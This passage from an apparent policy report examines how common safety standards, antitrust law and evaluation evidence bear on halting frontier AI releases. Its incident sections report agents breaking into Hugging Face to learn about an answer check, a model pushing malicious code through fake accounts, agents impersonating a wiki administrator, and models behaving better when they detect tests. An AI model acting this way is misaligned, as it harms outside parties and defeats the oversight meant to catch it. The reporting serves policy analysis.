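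The FAA also knows where every airliner is. When a panel blew out of a MAX 9 in January 2024, the FAA grounded only the 171 planes with the same type of panel and released each one as it passed inspection. No regulator could track down and suspend every copy of an open-weight model. A hosted model is easier to repair than an airliner, because the developer can install the fix once for everybody.

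## How common safety standards would change developers' release decisions

Drug companies need the FDA's approval to sell a new medicine in the United States, so none can get ahead by skipping trials. American AI developers have no such assurance about their rivals, so a company that spends an extra month testing a model may lose customers to one that doesn't. Developers raise this concern in their safety frameworks, and in September 2026 several of their leaders asked for limits on the whole industry.

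### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic published its first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023 and promised in it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the pledge covered development and deployment. The pledge did not depend on what anyone else did.

Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a fuller reason. If one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not happened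 yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

The July policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also contains three commitments that depend on competitors. Two concern "highly capable" models, which could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress.

- **Anthropic is ahead.** If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
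- **Every competitor is careful.** If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay if necessary.
- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt the safeguard at a similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

These commitments do not cover a close race in which at least one rival is careless. Waiting would hurt Anthropic most in that situation, and it has not promised to delay, though it says it would strongly consider pausing. If it goes ahead mainly because rivals pose similar dangers anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its mission, must approve the risk report. Anthropic must also publish a comparison with its competitors and describe what it has done to encourage regulation.

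Other developers have similarly made some precautions depend on what rivals do. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that let it relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to acknowledge the change publicly and judge that overall risk would not rise meaningfully. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework treated some precautions as recommendations for the whole industry, which DeepMind might adopt only if others did too. The companies have reserved the right to release a model early because of a rival, but these clauses don't prove that any of them has done so.

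### What company leaders asked for in September

On 12 September, Dario Amodei called for slower AI progress. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026): AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face break-in had shown how a group of agents could attack targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6–12 months a more capable group could take over the internet.

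OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk quickly agreed. Within nine hours the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. They were not offering to stop. Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make models safe, with outsiders confirming that they had, and attached different conditions to each part of the plan:

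- Anthropic would give outside evaluators employee-like access immediately, whatever its rivals did.
- Common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress would need coordination among companies in democratic countries, and some of it would need government support.
- Agreements with authoritarian countries would need governments to negotiate them and find ways to check compliance.

Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, also asked for a national testing law that could block unsafe models and a ban on selling the most advanced chips to adversaries such as China (Berkowitz, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, 2026). Altman promised to admit evaluators too. He welcomed federal standards but said OpenAI need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to address safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

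The unconditional promise therefore covered access but not speed. Evaluators can check whether a company keeps its commitments, but they cannot slow it down if it has made no commitment about pace. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei still considered a pause or a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable".

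Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the call came from the company winning the race, which was preparing to sell shares to the public. When AI company staff and executives signed a letter in July asking Washington for a way to slow down, the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky replied that the companies "could just stop" (The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). A company can slow down on its own, as OpenAI did with its work on Astra in August, but it can also sincerely want everyone to wait and still have good commercial reasons not to wait alone.

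### Two labs and a market worth 100

Suppose two labs share a market worth 100. If both test their models fully before release, each earns 50. If only one releases early without testing, it takes 70 and leaves 30 for the other, but it can expect to lose 10 from things such as lawsuits and lost customers, so it ends up with 60. If both release early, they split the market and each expects to lose 10, which leaves each with 40.

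| | Lab B tests | Lab B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A tests** | A earns 50, B earns 50 | A earns 30, B earns 60 |
| **Lab A releases early** | A earns 60, B earns 30 | A earns 40, B earns 40 |

Lab A does better by releasing early, whatever Lab B does. If B tests, A earns 60 by releasing early instead of 50 by testing. If B releases early, A earns 40 instead of 30. B faces the same choice, so both release early and each earns 40, though each would have earned 50 if both had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to real AI labs.

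A penalty above 10 for early release reverses the result. With a penalty of 15, if B tests, A would earn 50 by testing and 45 by releasing early. If B releases early, A would earn 30 by testing and 25 by releasing early. Each lab would therefore test, regardless of what it expects the other to do.

Labs respond to the expected penalty, so if a regulator catches only one early release in four, the fine has to be above 40. The penalty must also apply to both labs. If only A faced it, A would test and earn 30 while B would release early and earn 60. A strict rule for one company can therefore leave that company worse off without making its rival any safer.

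Liability could have the same effect as a fine. An early release is no longer worthwhile once its expected cost to the developer rises from 10 to more than 20. Developers would then test without a special rule, as they presumably already do when a model's flaws would be embarrassing enough. The incentive to test is weaker when the harm would fall mostly on other people, or would bankrupt the developer long before it had paid for the damage.

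A published standard would also let developers start preparing for the tests during training. The Foundation for American Innovation complained in *What Should Be Done* (June 2026) that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to win approval.

Suppose there is also a rival that the rule does not cover, perhaps a foreign lab, and that it gains customers only if the other two delay release for testing. If it takes 20, the two labs share the remaining 80 and earn 40 each, the same as with no rule. If it takes 30, they earn 35 each and are worse off. Once the rival takes more than 20, both labs have a commercial reason to oppose the rule, even if they would obey it.

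The public might still want the rule. Suppose each untested release causes harm worth 25 to people outside the companies. Without a rule, the two labs together cause harm worth 50. With the rule, the only harm is whatever the outsider causes. The labs' profits are therefore a good guide to how hard the labs will lobby against the rule, but a poor measure of whether it is worth having.

How much the outsider gains from a delay depends on how far behind it is. A four-week test gives little to a competitor whose best model is six months behind, but an open-ended review could give it the whole market, which is another reason to set a deadline.

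### What formal models add

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) is the standard starting point for formal work on AI races. In their model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

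A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 minus its "enmity" towards the winner if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

For example, with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance that the AI causes a disaster. The second team could catch up by cutting its own safety to 0.2, which would give it a 20% chance of a prize worth 1. If it lets the leader win, it has a 40% chance of an outcome worth 0.5. Both options are worth 0.2, so the second team gains nothing by cutting its safety. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would do better by overtaking it.

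A rule requiring both teams to choose at least 0.9 would slow them equally. The leader would still win, and the risk would fall to 10% or less. This helps explain why a leading company might want such a rule for selfish reasons as well as good ones.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that extra teams and greater enmity can increase the danger, and that the danger rises as teams learn more about one another's capabilities. In Fudenberg and Koh's 2026 model, as Gan (2026) summarises it in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, two firms advance towards a rising safety threshold while sharing the risk of disaster, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to sustain a slower pace. These findings are compatible, though they seem to conflict, because knowing that a rival is close behind can make a company hurry, while seeing that the rival has slowed down can make it safe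 to wait. Evaluators who confirm compliance without revealing how capable a model is might give companies some of the reassurance they need to wait without prompting them to hurry.

Gan built a model to study how much competition speeds up development. In it, each lab divides its computing power among serving customers, capability research and safety research. A catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's stake, but a lab that finishes sooner can expect more of the commercial prize. Labs therefore have an incentive to go too fast, both because each bears only part of the danger it adds and because each wants to beat the others.

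In the main scenario, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. A common rule on how much computing power goes into capability research would stretch this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 4.1%. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the model is not independent evidence that the danger is that high.

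Competition matters a great deal in the model, partly because Gan sets its strength to account for the racing that other factors don't explain. At the racing pace, one more month of delay would reduce the cumulative hazard, a running total of risk, by 0.083. Impatience and the failure to count danger to others would explain racing on their own only if a month reduced it by less than 0.0075. Competition for the prize explains 65% of the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule, averaged over the two possible orders of removing the distortions. The share is 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%.

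Requiring more safety work would reduce the chance of catastrophe substantially, but far less than limiting speed would. If every lab had to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, five times the starting share, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%. The requirement does less than a speed limit because each lab would still gain as much by going faster. For the same reason, Gan expects the White House accord's audits to leave the race as fast as before. If one lab slows down alone, its rivals slow down too, but by less.

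A rule requiring tests before release differs from both of these policies. It would delay the income from a new model while letting research continue. Sales to customers do not affect the labs' payoffs in Gan's model, so we cannot use it to estimate how much such a rule would reduce the danger. Gan's model also assumes that safety research builds up over time and protects later AI models. If researchers learned nothing useful during the delay, slowing down would only prolong the period of danger.

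Laboratory experiments offer some evidence about behaviour, though with much smaller stakes. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game from Domingos and Han in which two companies choose safe or unsafe development each round. A safe choice moves a company forward by 1 and an unsafe one by 1.5. The unsafe choice always brings a higher reward in the current round but increases the chance that the company loses everything at the end. A race lasts nine rounds on average.

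*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants considered their rival's previous choice, and that those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. If companies behave similarly, a standard matters most for those trying to catch up. But the FRONTIER Act would put the fewest duties on a laboratory with no sales.

### Why the labs cannot simply agree

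If both labs in the example would gain by testing, they might sign a contract to do so. This is risky under American antitrust law because Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but ordinarily condemn agreements to limit output without considering the justification. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause looks like an agreement to limit output, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and selling products.

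Even if a court did weigh the effects, it might not accept safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI developers could reply that they would pause only when a test revealed a specific danger, and would still compete on price and quality. Felstead accepts that a court might be more sympathetic to them, but a company's lawyers could not count on it.

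The legal risk depends on how the companies design a pause. Under a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, a developer whose model failed a test for dangerous abilities would stop work on it, other developers would pause work on similar models, and everyone would resume once the danger was under control. If each company decides for itself whether to join in, there is little legal risk but also little reason to trust the others. A formal agreement carries the most legal risk, and separate contracts with a shared auditor fall in between. The features that would make a pause work, such as binding commitments, checks and penalties for cheating, are also good evidence of an agreement between competitors.

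Even if a friendly administration promised not to sue, state attorneys general and private customers could bring their own cases, and private plaintiffs who win can recover three times their losses. By 21 September, a lawsuit had accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally coordinating a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Public statements of support for Amodei's essay are weak evidence of a binding deal, but defending such a case is still expensive.

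AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so they could slow down together. The Trump administration dismissed the idea as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and permission to agree on limits (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

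Companies may not need a broad antitrust exemption. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. For instance, sharing a method for detecting jailbreaks is much easier to defend than agreeing on a launch date. Altman's remark about not waiting for an exemption makes sense for steps a company can take alone, such as admitting outside evaluators, but not for a joint limit on the pace of development.

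A statute would largely solve the antitrust problem, because obeying a legal duty is not a conspiracy. Companies can also lawfully lobby for that statute together. This answers part of Ferguson's objection, because a company that wanted everyone to slow down would have good reason to ask for either a law or an exemption. But a law would be better for the public than an exemption, because elected officials would set the limits instead of the companies selling the models.

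A private agreement faces obstacles besides antitrust. In June, when Anthropic proposed the option of a pause, it said that several well-resourced laboratories would have to agree on what would start it, what would end it and who would oversee it (The Irish Times, *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development*, 2026). They would also need a way to detect secret training runs. A statute can appoint someone to make these decisions, but it cannot by itself provide a way to detect secret runs.

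### How a common standard could go wrong

Companies may treat a minimum standard as all they need to do. There is no good evidence yet that this has happened in AI, because the relevant laws are new. Anthropic abandoned its pause pledge less than two months after California's SB 53 took effect, but it blamed competition, and SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety.

A strong standard could have the opposite effect on Anthropic. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors applies only if it has strong evidence that all of them are careful. A law that required every developer to prove it was being careful could provide that evidence and so trigger the promise.

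A standard might also weaken what Amodei calls the "race to the top", in which good practices at one company put pressure on others. He says Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. If every company had to follow the same rules, recruits would see fewer differences between them. Amodei's account is weak evidence, because he is describing personal experience and has an interest in telling it. A regulator could also easily reduce the risk by raising the minimum whenever one developer showed that a better safeguard was affordable.

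Delayed releases could lead companies to use unreleased models more internally, since a developer that cannot sell a new model can still use it to write code and train the next one. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its own systems, so the benefits of internal use are already large. OpenAI decided to continue work on Astra in isolated environments, which shows that development can continue when one kind of use is limited. No common standard applied in either case, so neither shows that one would increase internal use.

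Anthropic's policy already partly covers internal use. The company promises to publish a risk analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed. A law could require the analysis before wide internal use instead of afterwards.

Developers might also make models slightly too small for a rule to cover, or release them just before it takes effect. French labour law imposes many extra duties on firms with 50 employees, and an unusual number of firms stop at 49. There is no clear case of a frontier developer limiting training compute in the same way. OpenAI released GPT-5 just after the EU's duties took effect, although releasing it a week earlier would have given the company two more years to comply. That is only one counterexample, and developers would have a stronger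 incentive to avoid a stricter rule.

Large companies can bear the costs of a standard more easily. If testing costs $20 million a year, that is 0.2% of revenue for a company earning $10 billion but 20% for one earning $100 million. Fewer small firms introduced new medicines after the 1962 drug law, but there is no comparable measurement for AI. Exempting small companies helps them, but the experiment on falling behind suggests that an exemption may cover the companies most tempted to take risks. Publicly funding their tests would be better than exempting them.

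Concentrating the industry in fewer firms might also reduce the danger. In Gan's model, each lab races harder when there are more labs, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that splitting the industry's resources among more firms shifts them towards speed. This result is uncomfortable for competition authorities, but it is a poor argument for protecting today's leaders, because a common rule can slow a crowded industry without reducing the number of firms, and a few dominant companies would have more power to weaken the rule.

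The last risk is that customers and developers will move to where the rule doesn't apply. Governments can sometimes control a race to the bottom through regulation, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that this is much harder across borders. In response to the July letter, the economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American laboratories slowed down. No common standard has been strict enough to test whether customers and developers would leave.

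A country can reduce this risk by applying its standard to everyone who sells there, wherever they are based. In the two-lab example, the foreign competitor would face the same penalty as the others for sales in that country, though it could still gain customers elsewhere. Open-weight models are harder to cover. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) notes that openness has benefits, such as spreading innovation and helping defenders.

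A government could ban cloud companies from hosting an open-weight model that had not passed the tests. Most businesses would probably lose easy access to the model, because they rent computing power. A criminal group with its own machines could keep using it, so the ban would do more to protect the sales of developers who had waited than to stop the most dangerous users.

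## The evidence a regulator would need to stop a release

An official who wants to keep a model off the market has to explain why that particular model is too dangerous. The explanation rests on four claims, and each needs different proof:

- the model can do something dangerous;
- its safeguards would not prevent this;
- serious harm is likely to follow;
- stopping this model would reduce the harm, given what people can already get from its rivals.

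Evidence that a model's safeguards can fail may not show that stopping its release would prevent much harm. In the June dispute over Fable, Amazon's jailbreak showed that the safeguards could fail, but Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same flaws, which implied that stopping Fable would achieve little. A developer may also accept that its model is dangerous and still plan to sell it. Mowshowitz writes in *AI #181* that OpenAI classed Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework, and still planned to release it widely.

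### What tests can establish

Capability tests are the best-developed kind of evidence, and a successful attempt is hard to dispute. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has no statutory power to block a release, had Claude Mythos Preview attack a simulated corporate network. Ball and Frazier note that the attack had 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so the test did not show how the model would do against a well-guarded bank.

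A failed attempt is much weaker evidence, because the testers may have given the model poor tools or too little time, or the model may have performed below its real ability. Testers also run out of hard tasks. Before Mythos 5 came out in June, the evaluation nonprofit METR (2026) tested it on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the results fitted the trend from earlier models.

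Evaluators often depend on the developer for their evidence. When METR (2026) evaluated Mythos 5.1 in September, it had ten business days of access and ran a few tests of its own, but it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. Anthropic could also edit METR's summary before METR signed off on the final text. This arrangement may be enough for advising a cooperative company, but a regulator in a dispute would need the power to demand raw results and repeat the important tests.

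Test results also depend on the model's settings. In its August update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI tested capabilities at the models' maximum reasoning effort, to find the upper limit, but tested for disallowed content at the lowest settings, which most people use. Those low-setting tests are a sensible way to describe ordinary use, but a regulator worried about a determined attacker would also want to know how the safeguards hold up at the highest settings.

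Experts test safeguards by trying to break them. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI said it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. But the expert time needed to get past safeguards on biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours between two models released six months apart. A regulator who stopped every model with a breakable safeguard would have to stop them all, so it is more useful to measure how much skill and time an attack takes.

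In September 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. Because DeepSeek had published the weights, users could also have trained the model to stop refusing. A regulator that proves an open-weight model has a dangerous capability has therefore come close to proving that its safeguards will fail.

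Researchers can test whether a capability would lead to harm by running trials of how much a model helps novices. Anthropic reported in 2025 that people with access to Claude Opus 4 scored 63% on average when planning how to acquire a biological weapon, compared with 25% for people with only the internet. But planning is easier than laboratory work. In a trial published in February 2026, 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting tasks involved in making a virus. Only 5.2% of those with AI completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those without. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual steps, and the trial used mid-2025 models, so its results are reassuring about those models but much less so about today's.

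More recent trials may be more worrying. In a reply reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Amodei says Anthropic has seen "concerning results in bio uplift trials" and has blocked possible attempts to misuse its models for bioweapons. A regulator would need the figures behind that statement and results from similar trials of rival models.

Evidence about rivals is the easiest for officials to neglect. Ball and Frazier point out that OpenAI developed a model with similar hacking abilities soon after Mythos Preview. Stopping Mythos alone would have given defenders only a little more time. CAISI could estimate how much by running the same tests on every leading model, since it has agreements with five of the developers.

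### The incidents of summer 2026

ARI and its allies cited "this summer's wave of multi-agent AI incidents" when they asked the Senate for binding standards in September. Because the models acted against real targets, those incidents provide evidence that no laboratory test could.

The best account of the Hugging Face break-in is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR staff members and a contractor for Redwood Research, another AI safety group. OpenAI's agents had coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts, according to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026). They found that the agents broke in to learn about a check on their answers that OpenAI never ran. OpenAI's software for spotting signs of trouble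 in models' written reasoning was not running during the agents' evaluations. If it had been, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

AISI had its own incident in July, during a test that asked models to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The models had internet access, and the developers' hacking safeguards were off. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, an anonymity network. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that a subsequent review found 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations, across 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that such actions occurred in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs.

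In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The attempt failed, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm.

Anthropic also found four cases in which Claude models had got into other organisations' systems during hacking tests. An evaluation partner had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but had mistakenly connected them to the open internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that an initial search of about 141,000 transcripts found only three cases. In August, staff found the fourth, which dated from January, while gathering transcripts for METR. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked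 suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

The number of reported incidents depends heavily on how hard companies look and whether they disclose what they find. OpenAI, for example, was slow to disclose that its agents had hijacked a German website in May. According to Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, the agents used the site, an old wiki, to share work on their tasks, and imitated one of its administrators by using a Cyrillic letter in the username. A regulator who counted reports would risk punishing the companies that searched most thoroughly.

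Together, the incidents are strong evidence that current models can attack real systems without being asked to, but weaker evidence for stopping a release. All the hacking tests at AISI and Anthropic ran without the safeguards that the public versions carry, and the Hugging Face break-in happened during development. Apollo Research, an evaluation company, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that a test of the finished model could not have caught the break-in. The incidents mainly support rules on internal testing, such as requirements to keep monitors on and networks closed. The incidents were serious enough for OpenAI to say on 18 August that it would slow model development while it overhauled its research systems, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026).

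### When a model detects the test

A model may behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. In its March review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) disagreed with the report mainly on this point. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo trained o3 not to deceive people, and its rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model also recognised tests more often after the training. When the researchers altered its written reasoning to remove that recognition, covert actions increased, so some of the improvement came from the model recognising the tests.

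In the AISI incident, Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of a simulation, which a developer might offer as an excuse. To examine this, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the situation in a safe environment and found that the model's justifications for believing it was in a simulation were invalid. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar but weaker results. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

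An attack during a test is evidence of danger whatever the model's reasoning, but good behaviour is weaker evidence of safety if the model could tell it was being tested. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 when AISI and Anthropic examined them, but that AISI and Anthropic disagree on whether training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. A regulator deciding whether to lift a halt would likewise have to judge whether a developer's fix had worked or the model had recognised the test.

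### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's case that its models are safe enough shows how much the best available evidence can establish. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers models up to 15 July. It raised the company's estimate of the risk from misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer did not intend) from very low to low. The company's case rests on four linked claims: its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, the misalignment it knows about would do little harm, it is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment, and monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage if something did go wrong.

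METR published its assessment on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophe was low. They based this mainly on the models' still-limited abilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or its efforts to train the models to behave well.

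They could not rule out that the models were misaligned, and thought the report fell far short of what anyone would need to rule it out with confidence. They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker than outsiders would have expected.

METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called its review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication, although it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions. Developers sometimes respond to this kind of criticism. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research, and Anthropic was preparing changes to that report.

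When evidence is as inconclusive as METR's review, the side with the burden of proof will usually lose, so the same review would lead to opposite decisions under different laws. The FRONTIER Act would require an official to prove an imminent catastrophe, and the official could not stop a model using a review in which METR called the risk low. A licensing law would require the developer to prove safety, and the official could use the same review to refuse a licence, because METR did not think Anthropic had shown that its models were free of dangerous misalignment.

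An argument that depends on limited abilities also stops holding as models improve. Two weeks later, METR examined a different danger, that AI might speed up its own development. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A regulator relying on these findings in December would need to check whether they still applied to Fable 5.2, released in November.

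### What embedded assessors may see and publish

Evaluators have begun working inside the companies. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff had company hardware, desks and almost the same access to internal tools as its own risk-assessment team. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require narrow redactions.

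Even narrow redactions can hide most of the key evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive private data about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it might help competitors. METR was allowed to disclose this, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on points where experts might disagree.

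OpenAI signed narrower agreements with four groups in November. The terms of two of them are public in some detail:

- **Apollo Research** has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they will study whether models try to undermine efforts to align or control them, during training, testing and internal use. Apollo may publicly explain the limits on its work.
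- **Transluce** has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

The other two are METR and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. All four can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements but points out that they fall short of Altman's September promise of employee-level access.

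The assessors' independence is also open to question. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. This is a good argument against treating METR as a regulator, but a weaker one against using its findings, since METR has published conclusions that must have been unwelcome to Anthropic.

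In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their underlying evidence as they can, so that outside scientists can judge both the evaluators and the companies. Cotra helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in for METR but wrote the piece in a personal capacity. Cotra also thinks it is too early to talk of auditing, because companies' safety claims are too imprecise to verify and the field has no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control.

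A regulator could see what a company redacts from public reports if the law gave it access. None of the current agreements provides that access. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear procedure for raising urgent concerns. The procedure matters most for a halt, because an assessor who discovers a danger needs to know whom to contact and have permission to do so.

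### How often an alarm would be false

Suppose that one frontier model in 100 is dangerous, and that a test catches 90% of dangerous models but wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. Out of 10,000 models, the test would flag 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and 495 of the 9,900 safe ones, so only 90 of the 585 flagged models, or about 15%, would be dangerous. The test is still very informative, because a flag raises the chance of danger from 1% to about 15% and a pass lowers it to about 0.1%.

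A second test can help, depending on how officials combine the results and whether the two tests make the same mistakes.

| When officials halt a model | Dangerous models halted, out of 100 | Safe models halted, out of 9,900 | Chance that a halted model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| It fails one test | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| It fails two independent tests | 81 | About 25 | 77% |
| It fails either of two independent tests | 99 | About 965 | 9% |
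| It fails two tests, but the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 81 | About 248 | 25% |

Requiring two failed tests removes most false alarms but lets through 19 dangerous models instead of 10. The requirement helps much less if the tests share a weakness. For example, two agencies that run the same hacking benchmark do not produce independent evidence. A benchmark and an audit of how the model behaved in internal use would be closer to independent.

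The result also depends on how common dangerous models are, which nobody knows. If officials first screened models for capability, and one in five of those selected was dangerous, a selected model that failed a single test would have an 82% chance of being dangerous.

How sure officials should be before they halt a release depends on what the halt would cost and how much damage it would prevent. Suppose a month's halt costs users and the developer $2 billion, and would prevent $100 billion in damage if the model is dangerous. The halt is worthwhile if the chance of danger is above 2%, so one failed test is more than enough. Suppose instead that rivals offer similar models, and the halt would prevent only a tenth of the damage. The chance of danger would then have to exceed 20%, and one failed test would not justify the halt.

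A failed first test could still justify a week's delay to run a second, independent one. The week would cost about $0.5 billion. Around 18% of the flagged models would fail again, and halting one of those for a month would prevent an expected $7.7 billion in damage at a cost of $2 billion. Averaged over all flagged models, the gain from these halts is about $1 billion, twice the cost of the week's delay. This supports issuing a short provisional order before a longer final one, as in the FRONTIER Act, provided officials use the first period to collect new evidence.

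### Acting on weak evidence

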